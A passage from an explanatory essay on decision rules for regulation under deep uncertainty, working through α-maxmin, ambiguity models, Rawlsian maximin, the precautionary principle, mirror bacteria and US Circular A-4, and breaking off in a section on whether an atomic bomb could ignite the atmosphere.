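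Farber uses climate change and nanotechnology to show how the principle can give different advice. For climate change, he scores the cost of doing nothing as α times the worst-case harm plus (1 − α) times the best-case harm. He first takes a worst case of $1 trillion, a best case of no harm and an α of 0.5, which would justify spending $500 billion. He then makes the best case a $1 trillion gain from warming and sets α at only 0.01, but takes the worst case to be the end of civilisation, which he values at $1,000 trillion. The cost of doing nothing comes to about $9 trillion. (The estimate of the value of world consumption that he cites is actually $10,000 trillion, which would make it about $99 trillion.)

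The best case for nanotechnology included new cancer treatments, cheap renewable energy and clean water for everyone. The worst case was unclear, though studies had found that some nanomaterials damaged the lungs of mice and the brains of fish. Farber concludes that α-precaution would justify safety studies and limits on public exposure until regulators knew more, but not a halt to research. This seems sensible, but the formula contributes little to the conclusion because he assigns no values to the outcomes and never states an α.

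A more serious problem with the climate calculation is that Farber applies α to outcomes instead of to expected utilities, so an α of 0.01 has the same effect as a 1 percent probability of the end of civilisation. He calls this α highly optimistic, but someone who put the chance at one in a million would call it extremely pessimistic.

In the regulator's case, both policies do worst at the top of the range and best at the bottom. For any α, the rule then gives the same advice as a single probability located that fraction of the way up the range. An α of 0.5 means acting on the midpoint, which gives the same answer as minimax regret when there are two options. (The rule can depart from every single probability when different facts would harm different options, as with some of the bets on Ellsberg's urn.) The α at which she switches to restricting therefore depends heavily on the range:

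| What she takes as the extremes | She restricts if α is above |
|---|---|
| The outcomes themselves, with no limits on *p* | 0.05 |
| Expected utilities for *p* from 1 to 20 percent | 0.20 |
| Expected utilities for *p* from 0.1 to 5 percent | 0.95 |

Farber proposes that the White House budget office, which reviews American regulations, set benchmark values of α so that agencies would be equally pessimistic. A shared α would achieve little unless the agencies also agreed on which cases are too extreme to count. Two agencies with an α of 0.5 could make opposite choices about the same danger if one considers 20 percent plausible and the other nothing above 5 percent.

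### Weighting the probabilities themselves

Often people know more than a range, because they find some of the values in it more credible than others. In 2005 the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule, the smooth ambiguity model, that uses this extra knowledge. The regulator gives each possible value of *p* a weight for how credible she finds it, calculates the expected utility at each value, and passes the results through a curve, φ, before averaging them:

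score = sum of weight(*p*) × φ(EU(policy, *p*))

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility with an average probability. If φ bends so that losses in expected utility count for more than equal gains, the regulator is averse to ambiguity. The more sharply φ bends, the closer her choices are to those under maxmin expected utility.

Suppose she thinks *p* is either 1 percent, with 85 percent credibility, or 20 percent, with 15 percent credibility. Her average probability is 3.85 percent, below the breakeven. Proceeding has an average expected utility of 0.85 × 89 + 0.15 × (−120) = 57.7, while restricting has 50. Now suppose she counts any expected utility below zero double. (Economists use smooth curves, but doubling keeps the arithmetic simple.) The −120 becomes −240, so proceeding falls to 39.7. Restricting stays at 50 because its expected utility is positive at both probabilities,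 so she now restricts.

The doubling applies to the −120, which is an average over good and bad outcomes, and not to the −1,000 for the catastrophe itself. This keeps the regulator's dislike of bad outcomes separate from her dislike of not knowing their probability. If she knew that *p* was 3.85 percent, both expected utilities would be positive, so the doubling would change nothing and she would proceed.

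The rule also avoids the abruptness of maxmin expected utility, since an outlying probability that she finds barely credible has only a small effect. But she has to supply the weights. Farber objects that this may be impossible under deep uncertainty, and thinks the rule suits cases where people know all the candidate models but not which is correct. The rule also shares the problems of the single Bayesian estimate, since the 85 and 15 percent may have no better basis than a guess about *p* would have had.

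### Trusting an estimate only in part

A regulator may have a best estimate that is worth something but not worth relying on completely. In Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2007), in *Choice under uncertainty with the best and worst in mind*, three economists develop a simple rule for this position. They call it "neo-additive", short for non-extreme-outcome-additive, because it departs from ordinary probability only in its treatment of the best and worst outcomes. With δ for the amount of distrust, the rule is:

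score = (1 − δ) × EU at the best estimate + δ × [α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome]

Suppose the best estimate of *p* is 1 percent and α is 0.5. The part in square brackets is then −450 for proceeding and −70 for restricting. The scores are:

- proceeding: 89(1 − δ) − 450δ = 89 − 539δ
- restricting: 57.4(1 − δ) − 70δ = 57.4 − 127.4δ

If she trusts the estimate completely, she proceeds, because proceeding scores 89 and restricting scores 57.4. At 5 percent distrust she still proceeds, by about 62 to 51, but at 10 percent she restricts, by about 45 to 35. The scores are equal when δ, her level of distrust, is 31.6/411.6, or just under 8 percent, so even someone who trusts the estimate a great deal may reject the option that scores higher under it.

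This distrust corresponds to a range of probabilities. In a working version from 2003, Chateauneuf and colleagues show that the rule is a special case of α-maxmin. When δ is 8 percent, the range consists of every probability the regulator can reach by giving her estimate 92 percent of the weight and assigning the other 8 percent in any way. It runs from about 0.9 to 8.9 percent, and its midpoint is just above the breakeven. She may find it easier to say how far she trusts a forecasting model than to name the limits of a range.

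Chateauneuf and colleagues developed the rule to explain behaviour, such as the same person buying a lottery ticket and refusing a small risk of loss. Experiments have found that people give too much weight to probabilities near zero and too little to those near one. A better reason to use the rule in policy is that a model's estimate of 1 percent does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

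The rule handles very small probabilities awkwardly. A catastrophe gets a weight of (1 − δ)*p* + δα, which cannot fall below δα as long as the regulator considers the catastrophe possible. If δ is 10 percent and α is 0.5, the minimum weight is 5 percent, which is above the breakeven. Scientists could then lower their estimate from 1 percent to one in a billion and she would still restrict. But if she removed the catastrophe from the list of possible outcomes, its weight would fall from 5 percent to zero. To avoid this, she has to reduce δ as the evidence improves, but the formula does not include a rate for doing so.

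*Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* reports a related rule for problems that mix measured and extreme outcomes. Farber describes it as a weighted average of the best case, the worst case and the expected value of the better-understood middle. However, a definition he quotes uses the expectation of "all the possible outcomes", which would make it the neo-additive rule. Unlike the neo-additive rule, a version whose middle excludes the catastrophe does not require the regulator to estimate *p*. Her middle values are then 100 and 60, and with α at 0.5 she restricts once the extremes have a combined weight of about 9.5 percent, instead of just under 8 percent.

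The use of a weighted average of expected, lowest and highest utility goes back at least to the economist Michèle Cohen. Chateauneuf and colleagues credit her with providing conditions for it in 1992, for lotteries with known probabilities. The rule in *Precautionary principle as a rule of choice with optimism on windfall gains* (Basili, Chateauneuf and Fontini, 2008) matches Farber's description more closely. Its decision-maker is pessimistic about unfamiliar losses, optimistic about unfamiliar gains and neutral about ambiguity in the familiar world. Basili and colleagues had already distinguished familiar from unfamiliar outcomes in a 2005 paper, and Farber's rule very probably belongs to this line of work.

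The weight on the extreme has to be chosen with care when using a rule of this kind, even in the valley, which seems ideal for it because it has a century of flood records and no record of a dam failure. Giving the $10 billion failure a weight of 1 percent would add $100 million to the annual loss, ten times what the failure would add at the highest probability the engineers consider possible. It would be better to apply α within the engineers' range of probabilities for a failure, which keeps everything they know about the dam.

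### Allowing for an outcome nobody has listed

All these calculations assume that the list of possibilities is complete. Farber gives a reason to doubt it: if two models of a situation have completely different implications, people probably do not understand the situation, and it may behave unlike either model. Dominitz and Manski discuss a study that represented the American central bank as weighing three theories of inflation from 1960 onwards. The study gave two of the theories a starting probability of 1 percent each because economists had not yet developed them. Dominitz and Manski point out that in 1960 both theories belonged among the possibilities that nobody had described.

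The simplest way to allow for such possibilities is to add one more outcome, "something unforeseen", and assume that under each policy it would be as bad as the worst outcome already listed. *Worst-case expected utility* (2015) derives this rule and shows that it is a special case of the neo-additive rule. In the example it corresponds to an α of 1. With a best estimate of 1 percent, the regulator restricts once she gives the unforeseen outcome a weight of about 3.8 percent. She is assuming that restrictions would protect people from an unknown disaster as well as from the known one, leaving them at −200 instead of −1,000, but restrictions designed for one kind of accident might do nothing about another.

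Dominitz and Manski make that assumption adjustable. They give every possibility a degree of membership, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how fully it belongs on the list. These numbers need not add up to 1, so the regulator can include an unlisted outcome without lowering the weights on the others. She only sets limits on how much better or worse one policy would be than another if that outcome occurred, without specifying how good or bad each would be. Dominitz and Manski call such an outcome a "partially known unknown".

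Suppose one policy is better on the listed outcomes but exposed to surprises, while the other is familiar and safe. Let *D* be the weighted advantage of the exposed policy on the listed outcomes and *m* the weight of the unlisted one. Let *L* and *H* be the least and the most by which the familiar policy could do better if the unlisted outcome occurred. If the regulator adds up weighted utilities, there are three cases:

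- If *mL* is at least *D*, she should choose the familiar policy.
- If *mH* is at most *D*, she should keep the exposed one.
- If *D* lies between *mL* and *mH*, the rule does not rank them.

With a best estimate of 1 percent, proceeding has an advantage of 31.6 on the listed outcomes. If *m* is 0.1, restricting, the familiar policy, is clearly better only if it would do at least 316 better in any surprise. It would meet that condition if the limits on its advantage in a surprise were 400 and 800. If they were 50 and 800, the choice would remain unsettled, because the weighted difference could be anywhere from 5 to 80, and so could fall below or above 31.6.

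If she minimises weighted regret instead, the surprise most favourable to restricting can decide the choice by itself. Suppose she gives full weight to every probability from 0.1 to 5 percent. Her largest regret from restricting within that range is 39.2. She should restrict if *mH* is at least 39.2 and at least as large as the weighted amount by which restricting might do worse in a surprise. If restricting could do up to 50 worse or 800 better, *mH* is 80, so she restricts. If it could do up to 900 worse instead of 50, its largest weighted regret would be 90, which is more than 80, so she would proceed.

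Dominitz and Manski connect these conditions to an argument for the precautionary principle by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin. If most surprises are unpleasant, a calculation based only on known risks underestimates the harm from a policy that is exposed to them. In the notation above, that means *L* is zero or more and *H* is large. The argument then depends on whether one policy is less exposed to surprises than the other. Dominitz and Manski suggest that the safe options for climate policy may be those that cut emissions aggressively, because warming could exceed every model's forecast. This seems right about the climate, but changing the world's energy supply very rapidly could also bring economic surprises. Someone who took those seriously would set *L* below zero.

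The degrees of membership differ less from probabilities than they seem to, because a regulator who adds up weighted utilities can divide each weight by the total to get ordinary probabilities. If the listed weights add up to 1, a weight of 0.1 for the unlisted outcome is a probability of about 9 percent. The real advance is that she can set limits on the harm without describing it. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to choose a weight for the unlisted outcome, and they plan to study whether actual decision-makers find degrees of membership useful.

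They set aside a membership-weighted version of maximin because it can give absurd results. If every outcome has a positive value, an impossible outcome with a weight of 0 scores zero. It then becomes the worst case for every option, so all the options tie.

### What the regulator has to supply

The rules differ in what the regulator must know and in which value judgement they bring into the open.

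| Rule | Information it requires | Value judgement it makes explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Breakeven analysis | Which side of one threshold the probability lies on | How much benefit to give up for protection against a catastrophe |
| Maxmin expected utility | The limits of the range | That only the worst admissible probability should count |
| Minimax regret | The limits, and a full list of serious options | That missed benefits matter as much as avoidable losses of the same size |
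| α-maxmin | The limits | How much pessimism is appropriate |
| Smooth ambiguity | A weight for every candidate probability | How much extra a poor expected result should count |
| Neo-additive | A best estimate, how far to trust it, and the best and worst outcomes | How to balance hope and fear where trust runs out |
| Dominitz and Manski's | Weights for the listed and unlisted outcomes, and limits on how differently the policies would fare in a surprise | How seriously to take a harm nobody has described |

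Some of these inputs mix facts with values. The neo-additive δ should reflect how often similar forecasts have failed, which people can investigate. But a regulator who wants restriction can raise δ until the formula ranks restriction first, and she can do the same with the upper limit of a range. It is safer to set such numbers before anyone works out which policy they lead to.

Every rule also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes, which can matter more than the choice of rule. Maxmin expected utility and minimax regret gave different recommendations for the probability range of 0.1 to 5 percent when a catastrophe under proceeding was valued at −1,000. If it were valued at −10,000, the breakeven probability would fall from 4.8 to about 0.4 percent, and both rules would recommend restricting.

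## When should policy be guided by the worst case?

Maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, is the most extreme of the cautious rules. Almost nobody defends it for all decisions. Even its best-known defender, the political philosopher John Rawls, thought it made sense only in special circumstances.

### Rawls's three conditions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. They might turn out to be rich or poor, talented or not. He thought they would be right to use maximin, because their choice has three features:

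1. They have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin secures for them.
3. The options that maximin rejects could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions were fully met, and he called the rule a maxim for special circumstances. Someone who had reliable probabilities could weigh a likely gain against an unlikely disaster. Someone who valued the extra gains would, by following maximin, give up something important to avoid a danger that might be tiny. And if the worst outcome were tolerable, there would be little reason to focus on it.

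The regulator deciding whether to let a technology proceed or restrict it meets only the third condition. She knows limits on the probability of a catastrophe. If all goes well, proceeding is worth 100 and restricting is worth only 60, a difference most people would consider important.

### A limited precautionary principle

Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in strength. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature, adopted in 1982, is much stricter. It states that activities should not proceed where their potential adverse effects are not fully understood, which, taken literally, would stop almost anything new.

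Philosophers also disagree about what kind of principle the precautionary principle is. Some treat it as a constraint on how officials argue, others as a rule for choosing a policy, and others as a demand for strong evidence before anyone accepts a new technology as safe. Farber lists vagueness first among the main criticisms, but thinks critics overstate it, because several writers have produced more precise versions for catastrophes. One of these writers is Sunstein, a leading critic of the general principle. As Farber reports, under the mildest of Sunstein's versions, regulators would only have to take account of very unlikely catastrophes. Under a stronger one, they would add a margin of safety, whose size would depend on its cost. Under the strongest, they would identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

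In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed taking precautions against the worst case when all three of Rawls's conditions hold. His example is a choice between two options. Option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the probabilities are unknown, B looks like the sensible choice, since the extra $50 matters little beside the chance of being shot. If the $100 and the slap on the wrist were each almost certain, A might be better.

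Gardiner added a fourth requirement, that the threat be realistic. Without it, the principle could justify banning radio telescopes because a signal might provoke hostile aliens. This requirement brings likelihood back in, since calling a threat unrealistic means judging its probability negligible, but that is much easier than estimating the probability. Farber's draft guidance for American agencies, in Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), offers a workable test. Agencies would consider a catastrophe of low likelihood if the analysis had the support of credible scientific evidence and did not rest on pure conjecture.

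Gardiner thought that climate change met the conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the large cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disputes the last point because he expects that a society following maximin on climate would pay far more for energy, causing more unemployment and poverty. "Manageable" is a weaker standard than Rawls's, which requires that people care little about what they give up. People can manage a cost and still care a great deal about the money.

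Gardiner also applied the principle to genetically modified crops, and the political theorist Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle captures our intuitions about the central cases, and uses precautions in navigation to argue that precautions can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. The paper may be right about precaution in general, but Gardiner's conditions could still identify a class of cases where maximin is reasonable.

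### Is maximin trivial, or too extreme?

A society that can remove a possible catastrophe at almost no cost hardly needs a philosophical argument for doing so. Sunstein takes seriously the objection that this makes the conditions for maximin trivial, because the precautions that people argue about are usually expensive. The conditions do exclude some choices, such as option A in Gardiner's example, which is better if all goes well and which someone who put a low enough probability on being shot would take. Still, the conditions are easiest to accept when precautions cost little, and those are the cases that least need an argument. Anyone who wants to apply maximin to costly precautions has to relax the second condition and find another argument.

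Economists made the opposite complaint about Rawls in the 1970s. Richard Musgrave argued that people would choose maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk, since anyone less cautious would accept a slightly lower minimum for large enough gains. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome, while another offers a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which seems absurd.

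Sunstein replies that the example gives probabilities, whereas Rawls meant maximin for cases without them. A person could use maximin when she knows nothing about the probabilities and still accept ordinary gambles. But Sunstein concedes that the objection can succeed under bounded uncertainty. If a regulator knows that the probability of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, maximin could still require her to eliminate the danger at enormous cost.

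His reply answers the charge that maximin is infinitely risk averse, but the rule is still as pessimistic as a rule can be, equivalent to an α of 1 in the α-maxmin rule. Rawls's second condition makes this tolerable, because extreme pessimism does little harm when there is little to gain.

### How often are there no probabilities at all?

Sunstein thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. They can often estimate them from past frequencies, and where they can't, they can usually set limits on what the probabilities could be. But he thinks cases of complete ignorance do arise, and that we face some now.

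In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) goes further and calls deep uncertainty an incoherent concept in practical policymaking. Like Friedman, he argues that people act as if they had assigned probabilities to events. A commuter may say that nobody can put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but she still goes to work. He therefore rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks and wants agencies to compare costs and benefits numerically. He also wants them to include a careful written justification, because estimates of tiny probabilities are so unreliable.

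The commuter's decision implies only an upper limit on the probability. But a regulator who can defend such a limit should compare it with the breakeven probability before she considers maximin.

Policymakers may also have a reason to focus on bad outcomes that does not depend on missing probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk-avoidance, the view that people should pay more attention to worse scenarios even when they know the probabilities precisely. The paper defends risk-avoidance as the better basis for both Rawls's theory and the precautionary principle. If it is right, the rarity of pure uncertainty matters less. But a risk-avoider who gives extra weight to worse scenarios still gives some weight to the others, so she is not following maximin.

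### What if there are many worst cases?

Sunstein's most practical objection to maximin concerns a society that faces many hazards at once. Suppose 20 of them might end in catastrophe, with unknown probabilities, and another 20 have outcomes ranging from bad to extremely bad, with known probabilities of between 1 and 90 percent. The society can eliminate any of them at a high price. If it follows maximin, it will start with the possible catastrophes, and it may run out of money before it deals with an extremely bad outcome that has a 90 percent chance.

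Maximin can also treat a large reduction in risk as worthless. Suppose each of the 20 possible catastrophes would be equally terrible, and removing each one costs $50 billion. If the society spends $950 billion to remove 19 of them, its worst outcome is exactly as bad as before. The rule can recommend removing all 20 hazards, but it doesn't rank removing 19 above removing none. The obvious reason to prefer removing 19 is that it makes a catastrophe less likely, and maximin ignores likelihood.

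A defender of Rawls can reply that the conditions should apply to the whole set of precautions. A society might care little about $50 billion, but it would certainly care about $1 trillion, so the second condition fails and maximin no longer applies. This is a good reply, but it leaves officials without a rule for deciding which hazards to tackle first. To decide, they need at least a rough idea of which hazards are more likely or cheaper to remove.

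### Comparing the worst case with the cost of avoiding it

Sunstein ends up making the use of maximin depend on a rough comparison between how much worse the worst case is and what people would lose by avoiding it.

Suppose one option's possible outcomes range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is less bad. Whether that is the better choice depends on what the numbers stand for. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a minor inconvenience and the difference between 10 and 15 transforms people's lives, the second option is more attractive. If dropping from −5 to −6 means that people die, avoiding that may well be worth giving up the larger gain.

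Or suppose a new technology could bring a gain of $2 billion a year at best and a loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would favour a ban, because a ban rules out any loss. But a country that can easily absorb the loss has good reason to allow the technology. Sunstein even sees a place for the opposite rule, maximax, under which people choose the option with the best possible outcome. It makes sense when the options have similar worst cases and one has a vastly better best case.

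He finds some indirect support in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people how to distribute goods in a society. Most rejected both maximizing the average alone and Rawls's focus on the worst off. They preferred the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum. A regulator could similarly insist on protection against intolerable outcomes and otherwise pursue the largest benefits.

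For Sunstein, maximin is most reasonable when one option has a far worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are not hugely different, and caution does not cause very large losses. This is looser than Rawls's test, because people may care about what they give up as long as they do not give up too much. It is also less definite, because two officials can agree on every outcome and still disagree about how much is too much. Sunstein admits that decision theory cannot settle the hardest cases. His closing remark that taking too many precautions would be acceptable ("so be it") fits poorly with his warning about a society that spends everything on one danger.

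### When precautions have worst cases of their own

Cautious policies can be harmful as well as expensive. Sunstein has long argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including the precautions. A ban on a genetically modified crop removes one possible disaster, but it might also deprive very poor people of cheap food. A stay-at-home order during a pandemic also harms some people.

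The philosopher Neil Manson made a more abstract version of the objection in 2002. If the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to justify stopping it, the mere possibility that stopping it will cause one must count as well. Someone can always imagine a way for that to happen. For example, deep cuts in emissions might cause a depression, which might bring to power a dictator who might start a nuclear war. The principle then both requires and forbids the cuts.

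In 2006 another philosopher, Martin Peterson, offered a formal proof that one kind of caution is incoherent. He considers a chooser who always prefers the act that is less likely to have a fatal outcome. He then adds a condition that many people would accept, which is that if an act's other prospects get somewhat worse, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it. With that reduction, the altered act is as good as the original. But it is also less likely to be fatal, so the chooser must strictly prefer it, which contradicts the two acts being equally good. The proof works against anyone who gives avoiding death absolute priority. It doesn't affect Gardiner's principle, which applies only when the other prospects matter little and nobody can compare the likelihoods.

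The philosopher Daniel Steel, who wrote a book defending the precautionary principle, answers the broader charge by requiring consistency. People must judge a precaution by the same standard of evidence and harm they use to condemn an activity, and they may not recommend a precaution that fails it. If several precautions pass, they should prefer the one with the fewest harmful side effects. Steel's term for the two requirements combined is proportionality.

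Requiring a catastrophe to have a scientifically supported mechanism deals well with the story about the dictator. If it only has to be imaginable, the standard rules out both emissions and emission cuts, so it cannot justify either. Requiring a supported mechanism still rules out unlimited emissions but allows a steadily rising carbon tax. It also rules out a ban on all fossil fuels from next Monday, because there is a well-understood way that such a ban could cause mass hunger.

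Steel's answer makes the principle coherent but leaves some hard cases unresolved. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might prevent extreme warming, but might also disrupt the rains that billions of people depend on. If both dangers meet the chosen standard, the principle can't be used to justify spraying, and people must find a safer precaution or compare the two dangers in some other way.

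Sunstein also argues, as Farber reports, that the principle seems to give guidance only because people fixate on a frightening outcome and neglect its probability. Supporters answer that people also ignore dangers they have never experienced, and that the principle helps correct this. People make both errors, so this dispute has to be settled case by case.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a good test of Rawls's conditions because nobody has made one and the case for making one is weak. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness.

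In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some had long hoped to build one, and most had at first doubted that it posed a major risk. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. They were more confident in some steps of their argument than in others.

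| Claim about mirror bacteria | How firmly they put it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them | Stated outright | The reversed molecules |
| They would evade many immune defences | "Likely" | Experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut up and did not reliably trigger antibodies |
| They could grow outside a laboratory | "Plausible" | Common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness |
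| They could kill the humans, animals and plants they infected | Possible | Reasoning about unchecked growth inside the body |
| They could spread through many ecosystems and infect a large share of species lethally | "Cannot rule out" | The earlier steps combined |
| Drugs and resistant crops would fail to stop a global spread | "Very unlikely to be sufficient" | Nobody could deploy them everywhere |

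The experiments concern mirror molecules, but the feared catastrophe involves a whole organism that no one has observed. In The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026), scientists at the National University of Singapore call many of the risks extrapolations and point out that nobody could confirm some of them, such as whether mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones, without creating the organism. British scientific advisers noted that the mirror structure might also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to kz24.news' Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Adamala and colleagues partly answer this doubt by noting that bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, so a mirror bacterium that the immune system overlooked might not need any special means of entry.

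The timing is also uncertain. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was probably at least a decade away, and two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that it was 10 to 30 years away.

Rawls's first condition is therefore met about as well as it ever is in practice. No one has records of anything similar, and the only experiment that would settle the matter is too dangerous to run. The third condition is also met if the scenario is realistic. The scenario seems to pass Gardiner's test, since each step has a known mechanism, although nobody has seen the steps happen together.

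The second condition is harder to judge. Adamala and colleagues describe the foreseeable benefits of mirror bacteria as limited. The bacteria might help to manufacture mirror molecules for medicine, but chemists can make those in other ways. They might also serve as living treatments, but that use is more speculative and also has alternatives. The Singapore scientists see hardly any benefit beyond the achievement itself. Modest benefits don't strictly meet Rawls's condition, which requires people to care very little about them, and a biologist who has spent a career working towards a mirror cell may care a lot. But society as a whole would give up little that it can't get elsewhere, which is clearly enough to meet Sunstein's looser test.

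One reservation is that "foreseeable" benefits may leave out the most important ones, since people who cannot predict what an organism would do in the wild may also be unable to predict its uses. However, an unexpected benefit would have to be enormous to compare with the loss of much of the living world, and people could still lift a ban if strong evidence of safety appeared. Adamala and colleagues explicitly leave that possibility open.

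The other reservation is that the losses from a ban depend on the stage of research at which it begins. Mirror molecules resist breakdown in the body, which makes them valuable as drugs. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, including etelcalcetide, which treats dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands. A ban on all mirror biology would therefore fail the second condition badly. Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on most of this work, but want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Their proposal passes Steel's test of consistency, since not making a mirror genome is unlikely to cause a comparable disaster. The remaining dispute is about the stages in between. The Straits Times reports no scientific consensus on how early restrictions should begin, and its contributors favour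 closer scrutiny as research approaches a self-replicating organism.

Governments have started to act, though unevenly. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, a RAND paper dated 31 July, that governments had not yet set out policy responses. But the Singapore scientists report that in the same month the United States classified the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research (work that could make an organism more harmful) and barred federal funding for it. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. No binding worldwide ban exists yet, and many existing restrictions do not cover privately funded work.

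This gap exposes a weakness in applying maximin literally. Rawls's chooser can be sure of the minimum, but a government that bans mirror bacteria can't be sure that nobody else will make them. The worst outcome is then the same with or without a ban, so maximin ranks the two policies equally. The ban is worth having because it makes that outcome less likely. Adamala and colleagues reason this way when they propose that anyone attempting to build a mirror bacterium should face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. Rawls's conditions help to explain why caution sacrifices little and why the danger is intolerable, but the policy also depends on a judgement about likelihood, even if nobody can quantify it.

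### What American agencies are told to do

US federal agencies face the same problem whenever they write a major regulation. Their main guide to comparing a rule's costs and benefits is Circular A-4, which the White House budget office issued in 2003. If scientific uncertainty is too great for probabilities, an agency may present several plausible scenarios, along with any information on which is most likely. If the uncertainty could change the conclusion, the agency should consider further research before it acts, though the circular notes that delay also has costs.

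The passage does not adopt maximin or any other rule for choosing between the scenarios. Farber criticises it for giving no advice on how to construct scenarios or what to do with them. His proposed replacement, which borrows from the rules for environmental impact statements, would require agencies to describe credible catastrophic scenarios, even unlikely ones, and consult the budget office about how to analyse them. Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment under which agencies would still quantify the costs and benefits of catastrophic risks but would also have to defend their conclusions in words.

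The Office of Management and Budget issued the final text of the revised circular on 9 November 2023, to take effect from 1 March 2024, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). The office announced in its official notice that the new version entirely replaced the old one. The economist Joseph Cordes, one of eight outside reviewers of the draft, records in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that the government rescinded the new version in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 text.

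The reversal also reduced the weight that agencies give to distant harm. The 2003 circular's default discount rate, the annual rate at which an analyst marks down future costs and benefits, was 7 percent, and the 2023 draft proposed 1.7 percent. At 7 percent, a catastrophe certain to do $1 trillion of damage in a hundred years counts as a loss of about $1.2 billion today, compared with about $185 billion at 1.7 percent. An agency using the higher rate could therefore describe the worst case fully and still find that it barely affected the total.

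Phillips-Robins notes that the circular is also limited to formal rulemaking, so it would ordinarily not cover a decision about which research to fund, such as the American refusal to pay for mirror organisms.

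## Can poorly understood extreme outcomes decide the whole question?

Officials who weigh probabilities still have to decide how much a barely understood outcome should count. It can outweigh all the outcomes they understand better, because the argument that it is extremely unlikely may be wrong, or because harm may grow faster than probability shrinks as outcomes get worse.

### When a safety argument is flawed

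Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. It leaves out the chance that its writers made a mistake they haven't noticed. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

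Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. The first term is almost exactly one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, which is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe would kill 6.5 billion people, roughly the world's population when Ord and colleagues wrote, the expected number of deaths rises from 6.5 to about 6,500.

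The allowance for error matters only when the original estimate is tiny. If it had been 10 percent, the same allowance would hardly have changed it. The allowance also nearly always raises a tiny estimate, because almost any probability of catastrophe if the estimate is flawed is higher than one in a billion.

We have some evidence of how often arguments fail. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get doses wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Both figures come from medicine and may not carry over to physics, but physicists also make mistakes. Lord Kelvin, for example, calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.

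The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so someone who finds a mistake in it should go back to roughly what they would have believed without the argument. The chance they then assign to catastrophe may be very small for an activity with no known way of causing harm, but large for one with a well-understood route to disaster.

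Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning might be mistaken. Even with a 90 percent chance that people should take such reports at face value, the remaining 10 percent would raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe said in 1982 that he had never believed it, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. In 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculations in a secret report. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that a self-sustaining reaction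 was unlikely at any temperature, because the air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions produced.

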